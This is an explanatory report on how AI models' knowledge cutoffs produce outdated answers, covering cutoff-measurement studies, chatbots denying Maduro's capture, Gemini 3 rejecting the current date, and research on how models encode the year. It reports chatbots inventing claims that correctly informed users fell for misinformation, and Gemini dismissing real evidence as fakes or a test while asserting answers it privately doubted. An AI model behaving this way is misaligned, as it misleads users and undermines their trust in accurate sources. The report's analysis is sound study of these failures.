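# Knowledge Cutoffs and Outdated World Models as a Source of Unforeseen AI Harms

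## How a model's picture of the world goes out of date

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that collection contains nothing. People go on using the model for months or years past that date, while governments fall, programmers rename software commands and doctors revise their advice. Unless someone supplies newer information, the model's answers still reflect the old documents. Many of the resulting errors are trivial, but some do harm that is hard to catch, because outdated answers read just like current ones.

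### Training, release and retirement

A model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can state without looking anything up, is encoded in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation of a text it rates as likely. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the parameters come to encode facts, because a model that encodes who governs France is better at predicting the text of French newspapers.

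This training procedure makes almost no use of dates. It raises the likelihood of whatever text it is given, true or false, old or new. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add that models cannot reliably distinguish facts that never change, such as theorems, from facts that do, such as the name of a president. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so however many users mention last week's election, the next person to open a new conversation would get the same answer as the first.

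After gathering the training documents, developers still have months of work to do before they release a model to the public. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Pre-training on general web text takes several months and produces a base model. Developers then improve the model by training it on cleaner, specialised material, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools.

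Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for that model, a release date of 1 September 2026, and an earliest retirement date of 1 September 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for its model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's launch date on Amazon's cloud as 8 September 2026 and its earliest retirement date there as 8 September 2027. By those retirement dates, Fable 5.1's newest training data will be about fourteen months old, and Astra's more than sixteen. Cheaper models can be further out of date. When Fable 5.1 was released, Anthropic's fastest model was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended eighteen months earlier, in February 2025.

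A new release does not always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but its cutoff is still June 2026 if the date in TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a third-party listing, is right. Shankar estimates that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 up to the summer of 2026 came from a single pre-training run with data ending around late December 2025, though he labels this speculation. If he is right, several generations of models improved in reasoning and behaviour while their knowledge of the world stayed the same.

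Retraining a model every week to keep it current would cost too much. Pre-training is among the most expensive steps in building a model, and Wikipedia alone changes about every two seconds. It is cheaper to continue training the finished model on new documents only. But the new facts go into the same parameters as the old ones, and adjusting those parameters can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that this is why major updates are rare. Mohsin and colleagues point to the opposite danger as well, which is that a model that forgets nothing also keeps everything that is no longer true. The developer therefore has to preserve some facts and overwrite others at the same time, without a list of which are which.

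### The stated cutoff and the effective one

Developers have begun to qualify the single cutoff date, which suggests that a model has full knowledge up to that date and none after it. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and a separate date for the end of the training data. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data at July 2025, five months after the reliable date. The gap is wider in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge limited to January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* includes the same warning, which does not specify the domains.

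The date up to which a model's knowledge of a given subject in fact reaches is its effective cutoff. The term comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who also found a way to measure it without access to the training documents. Their instrument is perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. If the model assigns probability p(i) to the i-th of N pieces, given the pieces before it, then

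perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(i) )

and a low value means the text is familiar. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening of each version through a range of models, dropped the extreme scores and averaged the rest month by month. The month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose Wikipedia the model matches best.

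The method gave the expected result for three older models. Their training collection included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama, a more recent open model at the time, had a 2023 snapshot in its data, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues could explain the discrepancy because the data behind these models is public. Most of it came from Common Crawl, an archive of periodic sweeps of the web. A sweep made in 2023 includes many pages that haven't changed for years, among them copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training set came from versions older than 2023. Duplicates made this worse, because developers' filters for repeated text missed copies that differed only in blank spaces or citation numbers. An old version could therefore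 enter several times, while the fresh snapshot typically entered once. The builders of the March 2020 collection had deliberately included their Wikipedia snapshot three times, which allowed a comparison close to a controlled test. In models trained on a version without the extra copies, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

These results come from small models from 2024 and earlier, and they rely on perplexity, which measures a model's familiarity with wording and only indirectly indicates what it will answer. The effect also depends on the subject. For *New York Times* articles, which appear once and then mostly stay unchanged, the same method gave effective cutoffs that matched the stated ones. Effective cutoffs are pulled backwards for material that exists in many versions, which is the material that changes. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether this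 effect is as strong in the commercial models of 2026. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute behind one of the open models in the study, Marone said that the team had also tried the method on closed models but could not verify the findings.

Pęzik and colleagues tested models more directly, by asking them questions. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then reviewed the questions by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have worked out before the event, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. This left roughly seven questions for each week. They told each model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 2, in close agreement with two human annotators. A statistical routine then searched the sequence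 of scores for dates at which the average dropped abruptly. The researchers also asked each model for its own cutoff.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
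| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The models' own answers are poor evidence of their cutoffs. Of these five, only GPT-4o gave a date that fits the measurement, and the others gave dates between six months and two years too early. Giving an early date did not make the models cautious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b placed its cutoff two years too early but still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, with an average score of 0.19 out of 2. Those answers give users no sign that anything is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the time, so its users nearly always get that sign.

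Some models show two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues tentatively attribute to separate stages of training. That explanation is doubtful for the earlier drop. At least eleven models from nine developers have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage in the same week. Part of that drop may instead come from the questions, or from web data the companies have in common. The explanation is more credible for the later drops, because they are steeper and mostly fall within several months of the date the developer gave.

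Shankar's quiz extends the comparison to August 2026. He gave each model eight-way multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days and estimated its cutoff as the point where the error rate was halfway through its rise. The estimate matched OpenAI's published date for GPT-5.4 but not Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for both reliable knowledge and training data, but the model did no better on recent events than its predecessors with a January cutoff. The same was true when Shankar asked about software package versions. He presents these as one person's estimates, but they suggest that a published "reliable" date can still be months too late.

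### The chance that a fact has changed

How much an old cutoff matters depends on the fact. Mohsin and colleagues define the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when someone asks about it, given that it was true at the cutoff. This probability stays near zero for a theorem but, in the evidence they collect, passes one half within six months for the fastest-moving subjects.

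A simple formula gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose a fact changes at random but at a constant rate, on average once every T months. Over a short stretch of d months it survives with probability of about 1 − d/T. A gap of g months contains g/d such stretches, so it survives them all with probability (1 − d/T)^(g/d), which approaches exp(−g/T) as the stretches get shorter. The chance that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

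P(changed) = 1 − exp(−g/T)

If the holders of a public office stay for 48 months on average and the gap is 18 months, the age of Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge in September 2026, then g/T is 0.375. The chance that someone else now holds the office is 1 − exp(−0.375), or about 31 per cent. If a task depends on five such offices, and they change hands independently, the chance that at least one name is out of date is about 85 per cent. The figure of one half within six months corresponds to a T of just under nine months, and after an 18-month gap only one in eight facts of that kind is still true.

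The gap has to be measured from the effective cutoff. In December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash is nine months past its stated cutoff, which gives a 17 per cent chance that the same office has changed hands. If politics is one of the domains where its knowledge stops at January 2025, the gap is 23 months and the chance is 38 per cent.

A constant rate means that a change is as likely next month as in any other month, however long the present state of affairs has lasted. Elections don't fit this assumption because they follow a calendar. If a president began a fixed four-year term just before the cutoff, the chance of a new president after 18 months is far below 31 per cent, since only death, resignation or removal could bring one in. If an election fell inside the gap and the incumbent could not stand again, a new president is close to certain. This error is fairly harmless, because the electoral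 calendar is in the old documents and a model can reason from it. Sudden reversals are a worse problem, because a coup, a court ruling or the withdrawal of a drug follows no calendar and is hard to predict from past frequency. Where one ruler has held power for twenty years, T looks very long and the formula returns a small number right up to the day of the overthrow. Even where the probability is about right, it does not show what the new answer is.

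### Stale, invented, ignorant and dishonest answers

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, an indirect question about whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers calls for intervention. The model relied on higher, less protective American thresholds and did not indicate that they might be out of date. European Union rules had set the biological limit at exactly 15 in February 2024. The example does not separate the effect of place from that of date, since American and European limits can differ in any year. The effect of date would be clearer if the factory were in Europe and the manager asking the question said so.

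A model with nothing about lead limits in its stored knowledge is ignorant, and the proper reply is that it does not know. If it gives the European limit from before February 2024 as though it still applied, it has a stale belief, one that was true and has stopped being true. If it produces a figure that no regulator ever adopted, the answer is a fabrication. And if its stored knowledge includes the new limit, but it tells the manager that 15 is nothing to worry about because that is plainly what the manager hopes to hear, it is lying. ("Belief" implies nothing about an inner life here. It means whatever the model treats as true when nothing in the conversation pushes it to answer otherwise.)

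A stale answer, a fabrication and a lie may be worded identically and do the same harm to the worker with lead in the blood, but they need different remedies. Mohsin and colleagues trace much fabrication to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance p of being right then has an expected score of p, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so training towards such scores teaches a model to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so with a penalty of one point the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. Such penalties do very little about stale beliefs, because a model trained on hundreds of documents that give the old lead limit may be 95 per cent sure of it, and no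 sensible penalty would then stop it from answering.

Detecting a lie requires another check, which compares the model's answer with its belief. An answer is honest if it matches the model's belief and accurate if it matches the world. The outdated answer about lead is honest but inaccurate. An answer can also be dishonest but accurate, as when a model still believes the old limit applies but tells a worried union representative that 15 is too high, just to be agreeable.

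Developers test the two properties separately, and the results can move in opposite directions. Anthropic (2026) asks its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and counts the right, wrong and declined answers. It also uses a public test called MASK to check whether a model under pressure will assert something it believes to be false. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the factual questions, once right answers are weighed against wrong ones, but worse on MASK. Neither test measures outdated knowledge separately. The factual test counts both outdated and invented answers as wrong, and a model whose knowledge ended in 2023 could get a perfect score on MASK by never contradicting its outdated beliefs.

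### What makes a harm unforeseen

Here, a harm is unforeseen when the model's picture of the situation lacks the fact that makes the action harmful. In the lead example, that picture contains a worker, a reading of 15 and an old limit well above it, so the model predicts that nothing bad will happen if the worker carries on. Asking the model to think harder, list the risks or be completely candid will only bring out more of the same picture, which doesn't include the new limit. By contrast, if a model recommends a solvent and its stored knowledge includes the fact that the solvent is toxic, an honest answer to a direct question would reveal the harm.

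A model can anticipate in general that some rules will have changed since its cutoff, and the formula above is one way of doing so. But that falls short of foreseeing this harm, because a warning that applies equally to every regulation the model has learned gives the factory manager no particular reason to check the one about lead.

The missing fact may still be available elsewhere. A search could fetch the current directive, though Pęzik and colleagues caution that models with search tools may fail to identify a question as time-sensitive, or may get incomplete results. The model's internal activity might contain some trace of the belief's age. An occupational physician who reads the advice before anyone acts on it may know the new limit, but one who learned the old limit and has not checked since will miss the error.

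## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time, the magazine *Wired* asked four AI chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, and two replied that this had not happened.

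According to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, *Wired* tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. It also tested Perplexity, a search service that advertises "real-time answers". ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and stated that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the user might have been misled by sensational headlines or misinformation on social media, or might have confused sanctions and criminal charges with military action. Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and attributed any sensational claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

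Claude first replied that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and reported what had happened. Gemini also answered correctly, according to *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *Wired* had asked for comment. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, it no longer made the error. Slashdot readers reported that afternoon that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were giving up-to-date answers, with links to news stories.

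### The dispute over the cause

*Wired* called the denials "expected behavior". The magazine used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2024, fifteen months before the raid. Marcus told *Wired* that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejected this explanation in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and if the cutoff were the real limit, both answers would have been out of date. The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in search routing, the automatic decision whether to answer from stored knowledge or to search. OpenAI tells customers that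 ChatGPT will choose to search when a question calls for it. The Tow Center therefore considers it a product defect when ChatGPT fails to search on a plain question about current events, and argues that *Wired*'s wording shifts the blame to users.

The argument has gaps. The Tow Center inferred that ChatGPT had not searched on 3 January, and it compared only two answers, given two days apart, while news coverage of the raid was growing fast. Marcus suggests instead that OpenAI's staff had patched this topic by hand, though he has no direct evidence. A patch should have fixed the answer for everyone, but it seems not to have. In a comparison published on 5 January by Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, most assistants were accurate but ChatGPT was still ambiguous about the capture. This variation between conversations fits an unreliable routing decision better than a patch.

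*Wired*'s own test also supports the Tow Center's view. No model's training data could contain an event from that morning, so Claude and Gemini had the same limitation as ChatGPT, but Claude found the news by searching. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT needed to search, but not why it answered without searching, if that is what happened. *Wired*'s explanation would have been enough for a chatbot without web access.

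Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center interprets this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computation on the question, and that the answer may then have relied on old data. If so, a filter against abuse blocked the search that the question needed. The question may have looked suspicious because the event was so extraordinary.

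### How a chatbot decides whether to search

AI companies do not disclose how their chatbots determine when to search the web, and the method probably changes often and differs between platforms. In outline, the system receives the user's message with the earlier conversation and any settings. Either a small separate program or the model itself then determines from the wording and context whether the model's stored knowledge is enough to answer. A question containing the word "latest" is more likely to trigger a search than a request for a limerick. For a search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds extracts from them to the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. Otherwise the model answers without searching.

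Searching by default would avoid most mistakes in this decision, but the user would have to wait for the search engine and the pages. The provider would also have to pay for the search and for the computation to process perhaps thousands of extra words. Searching doesn't help with many requests, such as those for help with a letter or arithmetic.

A simplified calculation shows where stale beliefs cause trouble. Suppose the system puts the chance that the model's stored answer is right at q. A wrong answer costs L, a search costs c, and a search always corrects the error. Searching is then worthwhile when

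(1 − q) × L > c

If a system counts a wrong answer as 20 times as bad as a search, it should search whenever q is below 95 per cent. A model with no training data on a subject has a low q, so the system searches. But a model trained on more than a decade of articles naming Maduro as president might have a q of 99 per cent, and then the system will not search. The more strongly old documents support an outdated answer, the less likely the system is to run the search that would correct it.

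The remedy is to reduce the router's confidence in a belief according to the belief's age. By September 2024 Maduro had held office for about eleven and a half years, so 138 months is a reasonable guess for T in the constant-rate formula. With a gap of 15 months, the chance that he was still in office is about 90 per cent. Multiplying this by the original 99 per cent gives 89 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the router would have searched even though Maduro's rule looked permanent. This calculation requires today's date, which some models have rejected.

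The question was also evidence that the capture had happened. Suppose that, before reading it, a model put the chance of such a capture since its cutoff at one in a thousand. Far more people would ask why Maduro was captured if he really had been. If the question is 10,000 times as common in that case, the odds become about ten to one that the capture took place. These numbers are illustrative. Developers do have reason to make models wary of false premises, since people test chatbots with hoaxes and trick questions, but a search would have shown whether the capture was real or a hoax.

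### Blaming the user

ChatGPT's denial was probably an honest report of an outdated belief, since Maduro had been in power until that morning. But ChatGPT then made up an explanation of how the user had become confused, with no information about what the user had been reading.

A false answer about Venezuela leaves a person misinformed until they see the news. A chatbot does further harm when it tells a correctly informed person that they have fallen for misinformation, because this undermines their trust in the sources where they learned the truth. The Tow Center warned that such replies could persuade people that someone had manipulated them.

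The accusation was especially plausible that day because fakes were circulating. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, showed in EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* that someone had used Google's AI tools to make several viral photographs of Maduro under guard. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found an X user who admitted to making another such picture with AI. A person who had just learned that the photographs were fake could easily have believed a chatbot that dismissed the whole story.

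Perplexity's answer was less accurate than the Tow Center allows. The Tow Center calls it technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but that date qualifies only one statement near the end, and the reply opens by denying the invasion without giving a date. A reply that gave the date of the model's latest information, and said that this information included no such event, would have been accurate without accusing anyone. Claude's first response came close to this.

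ChatGPT may have kept making the mistake for months. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed Maduro's fall. One user's record cannot show how common the error was, but it suggests that the quick correction in January did not reach every conversation.

### What audits of news answers have found

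People who ask about Maduro's capture already know about it, so they can recognise a denial as wrong. Someone who asks only who governs Venezuela may not know about it, and would then have no reason to doubt an outdated answer. The EBU and the BBC tested many simple questions like this for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

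They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most frequent, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it. It must have caused significant problems in fewer than 20 per cent of answers, because that figure also includes answers with altered quotations and invented facts.

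One of the questions was "Who is the Pope?" On 28 May, five weeks after the death of Pope Francis, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked them, though Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German international broadcaster DW on its part in the study.

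Failed routing explains some of these errors less convincingly than it explains the Maduro denial. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' news sites where possible, which encourages a search. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, adds that the source ChatGPT cited in its answer to Yle contained the correct information about the new pope, Leo XIV. A model can thus give an outdated answer even when its cited source contains the current fact. In other cases, the search returns old documents.

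The assistants struggled most with fast-moving subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information probably explains part of the difference, but early reports of a disaster also contradict each other, so even an assistant with fully up-to-date information would find the earthquake question harder.

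The study also found an earlier case of a chatbot blaming the user. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science-fiction films or misinformation had caused the confusion. It had answered whether any astronauts were stranded at that moment, which RTP had not asked.

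Assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31 per cent of its news questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. Search gives a chatbot good reason to attempt more questions, but if it attempts them all and the routing fails, the user gets an outdated answer where an older chatbot might have declined.

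The BBC's own results improved between December 2024 and mid-2025. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity, the two that later denied Maduro's capture, did not. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the second round used free versions, while the first used some paid ones.

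The EBU still relied on the October 2025 study when it called for new rules on AI and news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year before.

In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of newer models that covered 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts. About 30 per cent of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9 per cent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. These results nearly reverse that of *Wired*'s test, in which ChatGPT failed and Claude succeeded, so a single question about a single event is a poor guide to which chatbot is more reliable.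 Forum AI's figures are also imperfect, because AI judges graded the answers and agreed with the company's human experts only 86 per cent of the time.

Forum AI did not count outdated answers separately either. But *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, an article about the audit, reports an error rate of 44 per cent on breaking news and 26 per cent on questions that do not depend on the day's events. One of Claude's errors looks like outdated knowledge. It attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when the American radio network NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. The shared surname may be enough to explain the mistake, though a model whose training data contained a lot about the late congressman would be more likely to make it. Claude's sources were on average the best of the four, so it was evidently finding good pages and still making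 errors.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots for outdated knowledge more directly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Among other things, they checked whether each answer was current and whether it allowed for the model's knowledge being out of date. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Full Fact points out that such errors have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements.

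It is still unclear whether newer models search more reliably. The published error rates do not show whether a correct answer came from a well-timed search or a more recent cutoff. Asking the same question every day helps to separate the two, because each model has a fixed cutoff. If an answer is outdated one day and correct the next, and neither the facts nor the model has changed, something other than the cutoff must have made the difference. A full test would also have to record whether the chatbot searched for each answer and what it found.

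## Gemini 3 and the year it would not accept

In November 2025, less than two months before two chatbots denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Google's new model Gemini 3 would not accept that it was 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to the model the day before its public release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, reports that Karpathy told the model the date was 17 November 2025 and it replied that he was playing a trick. He then gave it images, news articles and Google search results as proof. It dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and described what it called "dead giveaways" in the images.

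Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him. It also expressed amazement that the Philadelphia Eagles had won the Super Bowl in February 2025, which fits the article's statement that the model's training data ended in 2024.

The articles and the search results contained much the same news, but only the search convinced the model, probably because of who supplied the evidence. A user can paste in anything, including a forgery, while search results come through a tool the user does not control. If a trickster would produce a convincing article as readily as an honest person, then neither one article nor ten would change the odds that the user is honest. Karpathy was right but could not prove it from inside the conversation.

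Karpathy may also have used a version that was unusually resistant to correction. He suspected that it was an early build with an outdated system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. If that prompt gave a date in 2024, the model was following its developer over a user, which is what developers generally want when the two conflict.

The problem predates Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the previous model gave the right date in the Gemini web app but insisted it was May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another participant said this was expected because the web app gives the model tools for finding the date. When Google launched Gemini 3, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) reported in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the app had more than 650 million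 monthly users and that 13 million developers had built with the company's models, and any of those developers could make Karpathy's mistake.

### A present treated as hypothetical

Even with search, Gemini 3 still doubted the year in later conversations. In February 2026 a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro asked it some ordinary questions and read its reasoning, which Google shows in lightly summarised form. When he asked who leads the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning treated the search results behind that answer as suspect, because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president. The model wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". When he asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 as a speculative future product, though he was using it at work.

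A question about the vice-president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* produced the strangest reasoning. The model described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and supposed that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. Developers supply the current date to prevent this error, but the model treated the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further support for its theory.

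The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, but wasted a lot of computation getting there. His examples are a small selection, and a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't perfectly reflect what produced the answer. But other people had noticed the same behaviour at launch. When Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had Gemini 3 edit an issue, its reasoning described her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario". The edits contained no hint of this. The problem has also occurred outside Google. In May 2026 the Chinese model GLM-4.7, running in the search company Kagi's assistant, noted the correct date from its instructions but described it as "a date in the future".

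If the summaries reflect what the model treats as true, the answer about Hegseth was accurate but dishonest, because the model asserted as fact something it took for satire or an alternate reality. An outdated model usually does the opposite and honestly reports something false. Anyone who checks only the answers would also miss this problem.

The user also asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model misread this as a request for a forecast presented as current news, and it planned to include scheduled events. Such a list could report that a match or summit had taken place when organisers had cancelled it.

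One possible explanation is that every document about the events of 2026 in the training data was a forecast, a work of fiction or a mistake. Treating such texts as hypothetical was therefore correct during training, but most of those the model meets in use describe real events. The assumption that it is still 2024 has even less support, because Google did not release Gemini 3 until November 2025, so no member of the public could have talked to it in 2024. A model that accounted for the usual delay between data collection and release would estimate the current date to be months or years after its newest documents.

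Outsiders have guessed at two other explanations. Blair suggests that Google trained the model so heavily on tests that it came to expect them everywhere. Another guess is that it learned to distrust odd claims as a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document.

### The year implied by verb tense and the year stated when asked

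A Stanford University study suggests why supplying the date may not be enough. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) measured in two ways which year a model treats as current, and found that the two results come from different parts of training.

One measure relies on verb tense. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. Running through the years in order, the implied year is the first year y for which

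P(past | y) < P(present or future | y)

If a model gives more probability to "was" after "In 2022 there" but to "is", "are" or "will" after "In 2023 there", its implied year is 2023. In all 13 base models tested, the five words account for more than 90 per cent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little.

The other measure is the stated year. The researchers asked for the current year in ten ways, such as requesting a story that starts with it, and rounded the average answer to a whole year.

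The implied year comes from pre-training. The researchers followed OLMo 2, an open model from the institute Ai2 that is pre-trained in two stages on different collections of text. The smaller version had an implied year of 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The researchers also counted how often each year occurred alongside each tense in the two collections, and the counts shifted in the same direction. Post-training left the implied year almost unchanged.

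Across the 13 base models, the implied year was off from the end of the training data by about ten months on average, while the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.7 years. The smaller error doesn't make tense the better guide to what a model knows, because a model may have learned from 2023 newspapers that 2022 is over and still know most Wikipedia articles as they were in 2019.

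The year a model states arises after pre-training. When the smaller OLMo 2 had only been pre-trained, its answers to the ten questions centred on 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, all ten answers were 2023. To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, such as 200, the stated year shifted with them. Fine-tuning thus taught the model to answer consistently, and the years in the examples largely determined which year it gave.

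The two years also differ inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers found that tense was controlled by a single direction in the model's internal activity at the position of the year in the sentence. When they replaced the activity along that direction with its value for another year, the verb changed to match. They found no location that controlled the stated year across different wordings of the question.

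They then tried to shift both years in the smaller OLMo 2 to a chosen target year. For the prompting tests, they used the system prompt to state "The current year is" followed by the target, and tested 351 targets from 1900 to 2250. They tested the other methods on eight targets between 1988 and 2223.

| Method | Stated year matched target | Implied year matched target |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, without special training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
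| Year in the system prompt, after training with such prompts | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Weight editing aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight editing aimed at the implied year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Weight editing directly changes selected parameters to replace a particular association. Editing for tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the models still stated 2022 or 2023 when asked. Fine-tuning worked on tense only for targets fairly close to the original year. It moved the implied year to 2029 for a target of 2029 and to 2040 for a target of 2041, but left it at 2022 for a target of 2223.

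Newer and larger models gave mixed results. The 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 adopted every year stated in the prompt and 53 per cent of the implied ones, the best result for tense. The 9-billion version also adopted every stated year but only about 1 per cent of the implied ones. Google's Gemma 3 27B adopted 30 per cent of the stated years and 26 per cent of the implied ones.

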